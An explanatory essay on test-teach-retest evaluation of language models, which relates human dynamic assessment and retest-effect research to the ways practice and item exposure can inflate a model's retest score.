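# Practice effects and item exposure in test-teach-retest evaluations of language models

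## What is a test-teach-retest design, and what can a higher retest score mean?

In a test-teach-retest design, an examiner tests a learner, gives it help or training, tests it again and interprets the difference. Psychologists developed the method for children, especially those whose abilities they suspected ordinary tests underestimated. Evaluators of language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have adopted the same three steps. The retest gain is the retest score minus the first score, whatever caused the difference.

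The gain is the retest score minus the first score. It is harder to interpret than to compute, because a learner can score higher the second time for several reasons, and only some of them involve the skill the examiner wants to measure.

### How a language model takes a test

A language model is a program that continues text. Its weights, which are billions of numbers in many current systems, determine how it does so. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use doesn't change them. The user supplies a prompt, which may hold instructions, a question, examples or whole documents. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer ends. Its context is the text it can draw on as it does this, including the prompt and its own answer so far. An episode is one run from an empty context to the end.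 Nothing carries over from one episode to the next unless somebody copies text across or retrains the weights.

The program usually picks each token by a random draw weighted by the probabilities, which is called sampling. The same model can therefore answer a question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. Evaluators can remove most of this variation by making the program always take the most probable token, but the score still depends partly on which questions they happened to choose.

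There are two ways to teach a model. Text in the prompt can change the model's answers without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. This effect ends with the episode. A developer can also train the model further, which changes the weights and affects every later episode.

### A small example

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a small language model can apply an unfamiliar rule of calculation. She writes twenty puzzles in a made-up notation, in which @ means "minus" and calculations go from right to left. So 8 @ 3 @ 2 means 8 − (3 − 2), which is 7, while working from left to right gives 3. The first prompt states the rule in one line. A scoring program compares each answer with the key and accepts only a bare number. The model gets two of the twenty puzzles right.

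The evaluator now writes a lesson that explains the rule at length, works through six puzzles step by step and shows how to write the answer. On the retest, with this lesson at the top of the prompt, the model gets eleven of the twenty puzzles right, a gain of nine puzzles, or 45 percentage points. The evaluator would naturally report that the model has learned the rule, the kind of conclusion psychologists have drawn and argued about for decades.

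### From Vygotsky to dynamic assessment

Doubts about one-off testing are nearly as old as intelligence tests. Resing (2013) recounts in *Cognitive Education* that Alfred Binet, who devised the first widely used intelligence test with his colleagues, became convinced that it did not always give a proper picture of a child's potential. Embretson (1992) reports in *Measuring and Validating Cognitive Modifiability as an Ability* that a speaker at a 1921 conference complained that ordinary static tests, in which the examiner gives no help, measure what people already know and not necessarily what they can learn.

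Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist who died in 1934, developed a theory that supports this complaint. In *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age*, a translation of one of his essays, Vygotsky (2017) imagined two children who can both solve a seven-year-old's problems unaided. With leading questions, examples and demonstrations, one can solve problems for nine-year-olds, while the other can only solve problems for children of seven and a half. An ordinary test would give both children the same score, but Vygotsky thought their development differed sharply. He called the distance between what a child can solve alone and what the child can solve with guidance the zone of proximal development ("proximate" in this translation).

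Vygotsky's argument depends on what imitation shows about a child. Testers of his day counted only unaided answers because they thought copying showed nothing about the child's own level. Vygotsky replied that a child's understanding limits what it can copy, so an answer that follows a demonstration is still evidence about the child. He also predicted that what a child does today with help, it will do tomorrow on its own. Both claims need further argument before they can be applied to language models. A model can repeat an answer from its prompt without understanding the method, and a model with fixed weights starts each episode from the same state, so help in one episode can't improve its unaided answers in the next.

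From the 1960s on, psychologists turned the idea into procedures. Milton Budoff, who worked with adolescents with intellectual disabilities, gave them a static test, trained them, and repeated the test a day and a month later. He took a learner's potential to be roughly the posttest score minus the pretest score (Hahm, *Dynamic Testing*). In Israel, Reuven Feuerstein built the Learning Potential Assessment Device, a set of tests with which he hoped to find and then repair faulty thinking processes. *Dynamic Assessment in Practice* (Haywood and Lidz, 2009) treats testing, intervening and retesting as the common structure of such work. *Dynamic Testing* (Grigorenko and Sternberg, 1998), a survey of the field, describes procedures that aim to measure a person's potential to learn as well as what they have learned.

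Two layouts became common, which Sternberg, Grigorenko and colleagues (2007) named the sandwich and cake formats in *Dynamic Instruction for and Assessment of Developing Expertise in Four Ethnic Groups*. In the sandwich format, teaching takes place between a pretest and a posttest. In the cake format, the examiner teaches during the test, item by item. A child who fails an item receives a graded series of hints, added like layers of icing, until they solve it, and the score is often the number of hints they needed. The sandwich format is the test-teach-retest design proper, and Dörfler, Golke and Artelt call it the more frequent of the two in *Dynamic Assessment and its Potential for the Assessment of Reading Competence*. It allows long lessons but is slow, because the two tests are normally given on different days.

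The second test in a sandwich design is typically an alternate form of the first. Ideally, the two forms are parallel, meaning that they have different items but measure the same skill at the same difficulty. Less often, as in Budoff's work, the second test is identical to the first, which gives a learner who remembers the items an advantage unrelated to learning potential.

### Why a first score can be too low

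Elliott, Resing and Beckmann (2018) explain in *Dynamic assessment* that a static score represents a child's current ability only if the child fully understands what the examiner wants and is able to do their best. Sternberg and a co-worker saw this assumption fail when they studied analogical reasoning at a day school that taught in English in the morning and in Hebrew in the afternoon. Some second-grade pupils got no problems right because they had read them from right to left. The researchers had tested them in the afternoon, when the children always read Hebrew.

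Other cases are harder to interpret. Sternberg and colleagues also cite work by Patricia Greenfield, who found that children in Mayan communities were puzzled when they could not work on test questions with their parents. Children with little experience of tests may lack small tricks that earn marks, such as inferring the meaning of "absolution" from "absolve". In Joseph Campione and Ann Brown's research on guided learning, which Dörfler and colleagues review, children achieved significantly more with minimal assistance than their first performance predicted.

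The pupils who read from right to left would presumably score much higher if an examiner told them to start from the left. Their first scores were much too low, as the advocates of dynamic assessment held. But the hint would not improve their reasoning, so the examiner would be badly wrong to treat the gain as a measure of how fast they learn analogies.

Evidence is mixed on how much the assisted score adds in practice. Embretson reviewed the few studies by other researchers and found only weak support for the claim that dynamic tests predict learning better than static ones. In one of those studies, low-IQ pupils' school achievement correlated at 0.35 with posttest scores and at 0.29 with pretest scores, but the sample was small and the difference was not tested. Her own results were more favourable. In 1987, she found that people's initial spatial ability and their improvement after help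 each independently predicted how well they learned computer operations. Her 1992 study of people learning electronics also supported such improvement as a predictor. Dörfler and colleagues concluded that the wider literature shows a small advantage for dynamic tests. Elliott and colleagues, who focus on classroom use, concluded that support for the approach still came mainly from case studies. They add that good predictions are hard to make partly because a child who does well with help may return to a classroom that offers none, where that potential does not show.

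Evaluators of language models borrow the logic of dynamic assessment because a low score on a bare prompt does not always mean that the model lacks the skill. The model may have misread a terse instruction or written the right answer in a form that the scoring program rejected. People who use the model later can easily add the missing explanation or a worked example, so reporting only the bare score may understate what the model will do for them. Closing this gap is usually called elicitation, which means bringing out a capability that a model already has rather than teaching it a new one. A gain in score does not by itself show which of the two has happened.

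### Four parts of a retest gain

Let S₁ be the first score and S₂ the retest score. The gain G can then be written as a sum:

G = S₂ − S₁ = ΔA + ΔF + M + E

All terms are in score points. ΔA is the part due to a change in latent ability, meaning the skill the examiner wants to measure rather than the score it yields. In the example, ΔA is the number of extra puzzles the model solves because it can now do a right-to-left calculation that it could not do before.

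ΔF is the part due to format familiarity, which means knowing what kind of question the examiner is asking and how to give the answer. If the model worked out 7 in the first test but wrote a full sentence around it, the scoring program gave it no points. A lesson containing only the instruction "write the number alone" would have raised its score. The border between ΔA and ΔF depends on the purpose of the test. The right-to-left rule counts as part of the skill if the evaluator is studying the use of unfamiliar rules, but as format if the evaluator only wants to know whether the model can subtract.

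M stands for item-specific memory, the points that come from item exposure. Item exposure is any contact with the test items or close variants of them before the retest, with or without their answers. The lesson in the example works through six puzzles. If the evaluator took those six from the test, the model can copy their answers from its context.

E is chance. Suppose the model has a one-in-four probability of solving any puzzle, both before and after a useless lesson. On twenty puzzles it will average five correct, with a standard deviation of just under two. The difference between two such tests has a standard deviation of about 2.7, so a rise of three puzzles would be unremarkable. Chance also tends to raise the score when the evaluator retests only the puzzles that the model failed. The first score on that set is zero by construction, and the model will solve about a quarter of the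 set on a second try without any lesson.

The practice effect is a gain caused by taking the test or similar items with no teaching. It works through the first three terms and is not a fifth. A learner who has taken a test once knows its format, may remember its items and may have improved a little at the skill. In people, the effect is large enough to matter. A meta-analysis cited by te Nijenhuis (2007) found a gain of a quarter of a standard deviation on intelligence tests.

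### Why one difference cannot separate the parts

The evaluator with the puzzles has one number, nine. Here are four accounts of it, in puzzles gained.

| What happened | Ability (ΔA) | Format (ΔF) | Item memory (M) | Chance (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model learned to apply the rule | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| It could apply the rule already, but wrote its answers as sentences | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| The lesson contained six of the test puzzles with their answers | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
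| It learned something about both the rule and the format | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Every row adds up to nine, so the two scores are equally consistent with all of them. With two thousand puzzles instead of twenty, chance would account for only a small share of the gain, but we still could not tell how much of the rest came from ability, format or memory.

The sum is also a simplification, because skill and format can multiply when a learner needs both to earn a mark. Suppose a model puts its answer in the right form half the time and, independently, solves 40% of the puzzles, so it scores 20%. After a lesson it always uses the right form and solves 60%, so it scores 60%. Format accounts for 20 of the 40 points gained if we assume that format improved first, and for 30 if we assume that skill did. Anyone who splits such a gain has to state which comparison they used.

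Raw gains are also hard to compare between learners. The usual remedy in psychometrics is the Rasch model, which makes the probability of a correct answer depend on ability minus item difficulty. Embretson extended it to repeated tests. On the first test only the initial ability θ₁ counts. On the second a further quantity θ₂, which she calls modifiability, comes in, with b for the difficulty of the item:

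P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ₁ + θ₂ − b))

If θ₂ = 1 for every learner, one who starts with a 50% chance of solving an item rises to 73%, while one who starts at about 5% rises only to 12%. Both improve equally on the underlying scale, but their raw gains are 23 and 7 percentage points, so a table of raw gains would make the weaker learner look much less teachable.

The model corrects the scale but doesn't identify what caused θ₂. Embretson lists cues, instruction, practice, stress and the passage of time as things that may have come between the two tests. In her own study, she gave 582 Air Force recruits three equivalent forms of a paper-folding test within an hour, with about ten minutes of cues from hinged wooden cut-outs before the second form and a short lesson in strategy before the third. She randomly assigned the recruits to three orders of the forms so that an easier form would not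 be mistaken for learning. But all three groups received the cues and the lesson, so their modifiability scores combined the effect of the teaching with whatever they gained from having taken the test before. To separate the two, she would have needed a control group that took the same forms in the same hour without the cues or the lesson.

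## How much do people gain from retesting alone?

Embretson's recruits would probably have improved somewhat even without seeing the wooden cut-outs. Psychologists have measured this practice effect many times by giving people a cognitive test twice with no teaching in between. The average gain is about a quarter of a standard deviation, but it varies widely with the test, the time between sittings and the similarity of the two forms.

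### The size of the average gain

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies. Because the studies use tests with different scales, it first converts each gain into a standardised effect size:

d = (mean retest score − mean first score) / standard deviation of scores

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the mean. If a group averages 50 on the first test and 52.6 on the second, and the standard deviation is 10, then d is 0.26. On the IQ scale, where the standard deviation is 15, the same effect is about four points. It would move a person from the middle of the original distribution to roughly the 60th percentile. Some papers report Hedges' g, which is d with a correction for small samples.

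*Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) pooled 50 studies with 107 samples and 134,436 participants, and found an adjusted overall effect of 0.26. Scharfen, Peters and Holling (2018) extended this work to 122 studies, 174 samples and 153,185 people, some of whom took a test four times, and also found significant gains. *Retest effects in working memory capacity tests* (Scharfen, Jansen and Holling, 2018) found a gain of 0.28 on tests of working memory, which require people to hold information in mind while processing it.

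These averages hide large differences. In the working-memory data, the true effect is expected to range from 0.07 to 0.50, depending on the study. Gains averaged 0.12 on tasks such as repeating digits backwards and 0.41 on tasks that require relating several changing elements. *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Pallentin, Rummel and Danner, 2026) reports an experiment with much larger gains than any of these. In it, 203 people were tested three times, and their overall performance rose by about 10 IQ points at each retest, with the largest gains in memory and the smallest in creativity. An examiner who subtracted the meta-analytic average of four points from each of those gains would attribute the remaining six or so to something other than practice.

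Score gains in real selection procedures don't isolate the effect of having taken the test before. Hausknecht, Trevor and Farr (2002), in *Retaking Ability Tests in a Selection Setting*, followed 4,726 candidates for law enforcement jobs, whose scores on identical tests rose from the first attempt to the second and again from the second to the third. People usually retake a selection test because they did badly the first time, so chance alone would raise their average. They may also have studied between attempts.

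### More sessions, longer intervals

Gains continue after the second test but become smaller. The working-memory meta-analysis covers this in the most detail because some of its studies tested people up to seven times.

| Test | Gain over the first test | Gain over the previous test | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.28 | 0.28 | 95 |
| 3rd | 0.51 | 0.18 | 29 |
| 4th | 0.81 | 0.21 | 16 |
| 5th | 0.97 | 0.10 | 12 |
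| 6th | 0.93 | 0.07 | 6 |
| 7th | 1.01 | 0.09 | 6 |

By the fourth test, the average person has gained about 12 IQ points with no teaching. From the fifth test on, the gain over the previous test is too small to distinguish from zero. The two columns of gains do not add up because fewer studies ran the later tests, and those studies had larger effects.

In the broader meta-analysis, which covers many kinds of ability, scores stopped rising after the third test. Scharfen and colleagues suspect that scores on working-memory tasks level off later because these tasks are more complex and leave more room for new strategies. Speed may keep improving for longer than accuracy. *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* (Scharfen, Blum and Holling, 2018) combined 36 studies with 21,810 participants and found that response times were still falling at the fourth test.

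Waiting reduces the gain. In the working-memory data, the relation between the first retest gain and the interval is roughly

g = 0.322 − 0.005 × (weeks between tests)

The paper's equation predicts a gain of 4.8 IQ points for a person retested at once, 4.1 after ten weeks, and 2.9 after half a year. (The paper's worked examples give 2.55 and 1.43 points for the last two intervals, which do not follow from the equation.) The predicted gain reaches zero after 64 weeks, but other estimates of how long a practice effect lasts range from two to thirteen years. *Practice-Oriented Retest Learning as the Basic Form of Cognitive Plasticity* (Yang, 2011), a review of research on older adults, describes a study in which people in their seventies and eighties practised tests of reasoning, speed and attention for six sessions. Eight months later they had kept about half of their gains.

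### Identical and alternate forms

People score higher on a retest even when its items are new. According to Sommer and Arendasy (2025), in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, meta-analyses give mean effects of 0.37 to 0.42 for identical forms and 0.22 to 0.23 for alternate forms. New items remove less than half of the effect, so remembering answers can't explain all of it.

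How much an alternate form reduces retest gains depends on what its author changed. A surface variant is an item whose names, numbers or wording change while its solution method stays the same. Sommer and Arendasy report that alternate forms made up of surface variants often produce nearly the same gains as identical forms. This may explain why switching to an alternate form made almost no difference in the working-memory studies, where the effect was 0.32 for identical forms and 0.30 for alternate ones. Many of those alternate forms probably used the same digits, letters or dot positions in a new order.

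Retest gains also depend on the kind of ability tested. Salthouse and Tucker-Drob (2008), in *Implications of short term retest effects for longitudinal change*, analysed three data sets in which adults aged 18 to over 80 took 16 tests two or three times. According to Yang's summary, alternate forms greatly reduced the gains on most tests of memory and reasoning, but hardly reduced those on tests of perceptual speed and spatial visualisation. Embretson's paper-folding test measures spatial visualisation. Her three equivalent forms would have prevented recruits from reusing remembered answers, but on this evidence they would have left most of the practice effect in her modifiability scores.

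People can improve even when they never see an item twice. Yang and her colleagues gave 31 older adults new items in each of eight sessions. The number of correct answers rose for reasoning, speed and attention. The share of attempted items they got right rose only for reasoning, so the gains in speed and attention came mainly from attempting more items.

### Three causes and what each predicts

Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad (2007), in *An examination of psychometric bias due to retesting on cognitive ability tests*, proposed three kinds of cause for retest gains, and later researchers have largely adopted this division. First, taking a test may improve the ability itself by exercising it. Second, anxiety, unfamiliar material or misunderstood rules may lower the first score and matter less the second time. Third, people may acquire skills that are useful only on this test, such as eliminating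 wrong options in a multiple-choice question, or they may remember particular items.

These causes have different consequences for the test's validity, the degree to which its score reflects the intended ability. *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects* (Jendryczko, Scharfen and Holling, 2019) and *Different Perspectives on Retest Effects in the Context of Spatial Thinking* (Fehringer, 2023) both explain these consequences. The causes also differ in transfer, meaning improvement on tests the person has not practised.

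| Cause of the gain | Validity of the retest | Scores on other tests of the same ability |
|---|---|---|
| The ability has grown | Unchanged | Rise |
| Anxiety or confusion interferes less | Higher than on the first test | Rise only if the same problem had depressed them |
| Skill specific to the test has grown | Lower than on the first test | Rise little or not at all |

In the sum from the previous section, ΔA covers growth in ability, M covers remembered items, and ΔF covers a better grasp of the rules. Anxiety has no term of its own. Strategies for a particular type of item could count as either ΔA or ΔF.

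Few researchers believe that retesting alone improves a complex ability much, and Lievens and colleagues thought it unlikely. The clearest exception is learning facts. People who test themselves on word pairs remember them better later than people who only restudy them, and if the aim is to know the word pairs, that is real growth in what the test measures.

### Does anxiety explain the gain?

Anxious people tend to score lower on cognitive tests, and there are two competing explanations. Under the interference hypothesis, worry takes up attention that the test requires, so the score understates the person's ability. Under the deficit hypothesis, people become anxious because they are doing badly, and their scores are accurate. Only interference would produce a retest gain as people got used to being tested.

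Jendryczko and colleagues compared the interference and deficit hypotheses using a statistical model in which anxiety can both directly lower scores on individual items and correlate with ability. Participants took a figural matrices test, which involves finding the pattern in an array of shapes, at seven sessions. Anxiety distorted scores only in the first two sessions, and the distortion fell substantially between them, when scores rose the most. Once the model accounted for this interference, anxiety and ability were no longer negatively correlated, which is evidence against the deficit hypothesis. But scores kept rising up to the fourth session, and anxiety cannot explain the later gains.

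Other evidence suggests that interference has little influence on most people. Sommer and Arendasy report that programmes which only familiarise people with the mechanics of a test make them less anxious and more skilled at taking tests, but barely change their scores. Interference can still have large effects in unusual cases. The pupils who read their analogies from right to left had completely misunderstood the task, whereas the typical job candidate has taken multiple-choice tests before.

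Nor does removing anxiety always make a test more useful as a predictor. Reeve, Heggestad and Lievens (2009), in *Modeling the impact of test anxiety and test familiarity*, wrote the observed score as

X = T_g + T_A + T_F + E

where T_g is the part due to general ability, T_A the part due to anxiety, T_F the part due to familiarity with tests, and E random error. They then simulated how well X predicts an outcome such as school grades or job performance. Anxiety and familiarity could reduce the accuracy of prediction considerably, but the size of the effect depended heavily on how they were related to the outcome. If people who are anxious in tests also perform worse in a stressful job, then a score that anxiety has lowered carries some information about how they will do.

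### How test-specific skill develops

Sommer and Arendasy favour the strategy refinement hypothesis, which holds that people start with several methods for solving a type of item, some better than others. When an item is fairly easy for them (about a 70% chance of success or higher), they can spare enough attention to notice which methods work well and when. Over many items, they choose better methods more often and so gradually improve at a narrow skill, which they can apply to new items of the same type.

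The hypothesis explains why people still gain when the retest uses an alternate form, and why they gain more when the two forms have more in common. It also implies that able people should gain more from an ordinary test, because they find more of its items easy. Several studies support this, but Pallentin and colleagues found no relation between people's initial ability and their rate of improvement. An adaptive test selects items that each person has about an even chance of solving, so it should leave people less attention for refining strategies. Sommer and Arendasy cite research in which an adaptive first test did reduce the retest effect.

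Fehringer gave 141 people a test of spatial visualisation, tracked their eye movements, and observed their strategies changing during the test. Within each of the six difficulty levels, all items required the same strategy but looked different. From the first item to the last, people became more accurate, faster and more confident, and looked more at the relevant parts of the figure. Remembered answers cannot explain this, because no item appeared twice. People therefore already get practice during the first test.

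Researchers disagree about whether such skills damage the test. Lievens and colleagues studied 941 candidates who took a high-stakes cognitive ability test. Retest scores depended more on memory than first scores did, and less on g, the general factor that psychologists infer from the fact that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. Retest scores also no longer predicted the outcome the test was meant to predict. Sommer and Arendasy, by contrast, cite studies in which items worked the same way after retesting and the tests kept their usual relation to g. Jendryczko and colleagues judge the evidence too mixed to say how much each cause contributes. One possible reason is that test-specific skill includes both remembered answers and better strategies, but only the answers become useless as soon as the items change.

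### What coaching adds to practice

Teaching has to raise scores by more than practice alone to show a benefit of its own. Sommer and Arendasy report effects of 0.22 to 0.40 (about three to six IQ points) for practising sample items and 0.33 to 0.64 (about five to ten points) for coaching, in which an instructor explains the material, gives feedback and teaches test strategies. Coaching normally includes practice, so the two ranges should not be added. They conclude that coaching adds only a little to the gain from practice alone, and they attribute the difference to feedback, instruction and better pacing. However, they find a notable increase when coaching is combined with further practice. Hausknecht and colleagues also found larger gains when practice came with coaching.

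In an experiment that Yang describes, Paul Baltes and his co-workers compared tutoring with self-guided practice by randomly assigning 72 people, with an average age of 72, to three groups. A tutor taught the first group strategies for a type of reasoning problem over five sessions, with feedback. The second group practised the same problems for five sessions without instruction or feedback, and the third had no contact with the researchers between the first and last tests. The tutored and self-guided groups improved by about the same amount relative to the third, mostly on problems similar to those they had practised. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a modest advantage for tutoring. Still, an examiner who saw only the tutored group would have credited the tutor with a gain that people could make on their own.

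This makes many gains in dynamic assessment hard to interpret. If a child takes the identical test again after a lesson and improves by 0.4 standard deviations, the whole gain is within the range that retesting alone produces. Repeated retesting can produce larger gains. In another study that Yang reviews, 30 adults with an average age of 69 gained slightly more than a full standard deviation on two reasoning tests by taking the same items in eight sessions, without feedback.

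### Do gains reach general ability?

The psychologist Arthur Jensen described a hierarchy of abilities, with general ability (g) at the top, broad abilities such as memory or spatial thinking in the middle, and narrow skills at the bottom. He hypothesized that training and practice improve the narrow skills but not g. Te Nijenhuis and two colleagues tested this in *Score gains on g-loaded tests* (2007) with data from 64 studies in which people took the same IQ battery twice. For each part of a battery, they compared its g loading (how strongly scores on it depend on g) with the average gain. After corrections for statistical artefacts, the correlation was −1.00, so people gained less on the parts that depended more on g.

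They then reanalysed data from a dynamic test in South Africa, where participants took Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning with shapes, before and after training in the tradition of Feuerstein. The correlation between items' g loadings and the gains on them was −0.39. The items also depended less on g after the training, and participants with lower general ability gained more. The authors took this as further support for Jensen, and as evidence that dynamic testing raises test scores without raising the intelligence that the test is supposed to measure.

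The negative correlation between tests' g loadings and their gains cannot show that general ability (g) stayed exactly the same, because it compares gains across tests and does not measure the change in g. Suppose g rises by 0.1 standard deviations. A test with a g loading of 0.8 gains 0.08 from this and another 0.10 from test-specific skill, a total of 0.18. A test with a loading of 0.4 gains 0.04 from the rise in g and 0.30 from test-specific skill, a total of 0.34. The test that depends more on g gains less, even though g has risen. A strong negative correlation does make it implausible that most of the gain comes from g.

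Advocates of dynamic assessment could offer another explanation for the larger gains of low scorers in the South African result. They would expect people whom an ordinary test underestimates to score low at first and gain a lot after help. Chance and a ceiling on the highest scores would produce the same pattern.

Transfer is a more direct test, and most of the results favour Jensen. Sommer and Arendasy conclude from a long list of studies that gains from both retesting and preparation stay within the narrow abilities that people practised. Yang describes a large study in which adults aged 18 to 60 practised reasoning, memory and other tasks online for six weeks. They improved on those tasks but not on different tasks that measured the same abilities. She notes that some studies of practice in switching between tasks and controlling attention report wider transfer, but calls the evidence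 mixed. Pallentin and colleagues found ten-point gains in overall ability, but an overall score computed from retested tasks will rise if people get better at each task separately. Checking for transfer would require giving the same people tests they had never practised.

### Which findings depend on human psychology

People's gain from retesting shrinks over weeks and months because they gradually forget, which a model with fixed weights does not do. If an evaluator copies the first test into the prompt of the second, the prompt contains the full text of the first test whether a minute or a year has passed. Evaluators therefore can't use the 64 weeks from the working-memory equation to decide how long to wait before retesting a model.

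Anxiety is just as specific to people. A reassuring sentence in a prompt might change a model's score, but that would not show that the model had been anxious, and the human results could not be used to predict the size of the change. Fatigue counteracts the practice effect in people. Someone who takes three forms within an hour, as Embretson's recruits did, may be tired by the last one and score below their ability. Long prompts can also affect a model's answers, but evaluators have to measure that effect in models.

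People's scores may plateau after three or four tests because their anxiety has faded, because they have run out of useful strategies, or both, and we can't assume that a model given more and more worked examples will level off at the same point. The strategy refinement hypothesis relies on spare attention, which may have no counterpart in a model. It is plausible that models, like people, gain more on similar items and transfer little of that gain to different ones, because this pattern depends on how much the two tests have in common, but only experiments on models can confirm it.

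Even the quarter of a standard deviation is not a valid allowance for practice in a model's score, because the standard deviation in d is the spread of scores between people. A single model has no such spread, and the variation between its repeated attempts at the same test is a different quantity.

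## What counts as practice for a model that keeps nothing between episodes?

A model can show a practice effect only if something from the first test carries over to the second. This happens automatically in people, but with a language model it depends on how the evaluator runs the two tests. In the simplest arrangement, nothing carries over.

### Why a separate first test leaves no trace

Suppose the evaluator with the made-up notation gives the model each of her twenty puzzles in a new episode, skips the lesson, and then repeats all twenty in new episodes. The chance of a correct answer depends on the weights, the text in the context and the sampling settings:

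P(correct) = f(weights, context, settings)

Ordinary use doesn't change the model's weights, and each episode starts with no record of earlier ones, so the first test doesn't affect the retest. Every puzzle has the same chance of success on both tests, and the expected gain is zero. Of the four parts of a gain, only chance (E) remains. This follows from how the program works, so the evaluator doesn't need an experiment to establish it.

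Some precautions from human testing are unnecessary for a model that keeps nothing between episodes. Unlike Embretson's recruits, the model has no remembered answers to reuse, so the evaluator can repeat identical items within the hour. If the model saw published items during its original training, that exposure raises both scores, so it mostly cancels out when the evaluator calculates the gain.

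The argument fails if she puts all twenty puzzles into one prompt, because when the model reaches the last puzzle, its context contains the other nineteen and its answers to them. Fehringer's participants improved during a single test, and a model might also improve or might get worse.

### How exposure gets back in

The expected gain stays at zero only while the weights and the context contain nothing from the first test. Test items can return to the weights or the context in five common ways, and each leaves different evidence.

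The most direct source of practice is the transcript. If the evaluator runs the retest in the same conversation as the first test, the prompt contains that test and the model's answers. A log of the exact text the model received will show whether this happened. To find out how much the earlier test affects the retest, the evaluator can keep the final question fixed and change only the history before it. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) did this in *Knowledge After Collapse*, a study of models that had accepted a false correction.

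The lesson may also contain test items or close variants of them. The usual check is a search for long runs of identical words. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a search that compared 339 mathematics problems used in training with the held-out test sets and found no shared run of thirteen words or symbols. The researchers also ran the search on a set with known overlap to confirm that it could detect copies. Such a search can still miss surface variants, because changing a name and two numbers may break every long run in a short problem. Finding these variants also requires comparing the solution methods.

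Weights can change between the tests without the evaluator's knowledge. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns of silent updates by the companies that host models, and recommends recording the provider, version, date and settings. With a downloaded model, the evaluator can compare a digest of the file, a short code computed from its contents, before and after. Dutta and colleagues published digests for their local models and analysed hosted ones separately, because the providers control the revisions. An update isn't practice, but it can produce a gain that looks like practice or like successful teaching. Giving the model some unrelated questions on both dates may expose it. (Deliberate training on the test questions is a different matter, for a later section.)

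Saved notes are a fourth route. Some systems store text from one task and copy it into later prompts, which changes the context but not the weights. *Self-Evolving GPT* (2024) describes one such framework, which builds up a memory of experience across tasks. The evaluator can compare the stored text before and after the first test, and repeat the retest with the store empty.

The last way practice can affect scores is through the evaluator, who remembers the first test even though the model doesn't. Suppose she reads the model's mistakes, rewrites the prompt and tries the same puzzles again. After twenty rewrites, the prompt may contain hints that help with these puzzles and few others, even though it includes none of the puzzles themselves. Lin calls this prompt overfitting. A record of every prompt version and its score would reveal the tuning, and a clear drop in score on puzzles she hadn't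 used would show how much of the gain depended on it.

If a model keeps nothing between episodes, retesting it in new episodes without the lesson should produce an average gain of zero over many repetitions. A nonzero average suggests that the model was updated or that the evaluators overlooked a memory store. This check can't detect test items that appear in the lesson, because it omits the lesson.

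### Questions without answers

A model can practise within one context without any teaching. The clearest case is a prompt that contains many questions of the type on the test but no solutions, which Agarwal and colleagues tried in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024). Lampinen, Chan and colleagues write in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) that such prompts can improve performance substantially. People in retest studies attempt the items, whereas the model only has the questions in its context.

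Agarwal and colleagues suggested that the questions cue a skill the model already has. A page of algebra problems resembles the problem sheets in the training data, where competent solutions often follow. The model would then strictly need the answers only if the task were new to it. Lampinen and colleagues mention a related finding by Min and colleagues, that models can perform accurately even when the examples in the prompt have random answers. A model that needed the examples to learn the task should do badly when their answers are random.

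If cueing explains the whole gain, the gain counts as format familiarity (ΔF). It would be small for the made-up notation. Twenty unanswered puzzles might help the model treat 8 @ 3 @ 2 as a calculation with a numerical answer, but nothing in them indicates that calculations go from right to left.

Questions can sometimes carry information even without answers, though. *Unlabeled Data Can Provably Enhance In-Context Learning of Transformers* (2026) studies a task in which a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, has to sort points into classes. The prompt gives the class of a few points and leaves the rest unlabelled. The unlabelled points still show where the clusters lie, so the network can estimate the centre of each class more accurately, and its advantage grew with the number of unlabelled points. These points are more than a cue because they supply facts about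 the task that the labelled ones leave uncertain. But the setting is idealised, and the network still needs the labelled points to tell which class is which.

Lampinen and colleagues also raise the possibility that questions alone might help even on an unseen task, if the training data leave only a few plausible rules. A model trained on many invented notations might treat an unusual symbol as a sign of an unusual order of calculation.

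An evaluator could test the cueing explanation by replacing the questions with a one-line description of the task. If the questions only cue a skill, the description should raise scores about as much, and so should questions of the same type from another source. If the gain keeps growing with the number of questions, and only with questions from this test, the model is probably extracting information from them.

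### The model's own answers as examples

A model can also practise by answering the questions and then using its answers as examples. Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues (2025) developed a procedure for this in *Large (Vision) Language Models Are Unsupervised In-Context Learners*. The model first answers every question in isolation. In each later round, it answers each question again, with a prompt that includes other randomly chosen questions and its answers to them from the previous round. After several rounds, the latest answers count as final. The program never supplies a correct answer or marks one as right or wrong.

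The paper calls this joint inference, because it approximates a search for the set of answers that the model finds most probable together:

maximise p(y₁, …, y_N | x₁, …, x_N)

The x's are the questions and the y's are the answers. Ordinary testing maximises the probability of each answer separately. The results below are percentages of correct answers.

| Model and test | Each question alone | Own answers as examples | Correct answers as examples |
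|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, average of 13 language tasks | 60.1 | 79.3 | 82.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K (school maths problems) | 42.5 | 52.8 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GSM8K | 52.2 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects) | 37.3 | 36.4 | 38.7 |
| GPT-4o, ImageNet-100 (sorting photographs) | 76.1 | 79.0 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4o, MMMU (questions with images) | 66.4 | 68.6 | not tested |

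Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose 39 points without any teaching, which is more than most teaching effects in people. The model could probably already solve most of the problems, and the examples determined how it set out its reasoning and gave the result. A model built for mathematics is unlikely to have learned school arithmetic from its own answers. Correct examples also helped no more than its own did, which suggests that it didn't lack mathematical information.

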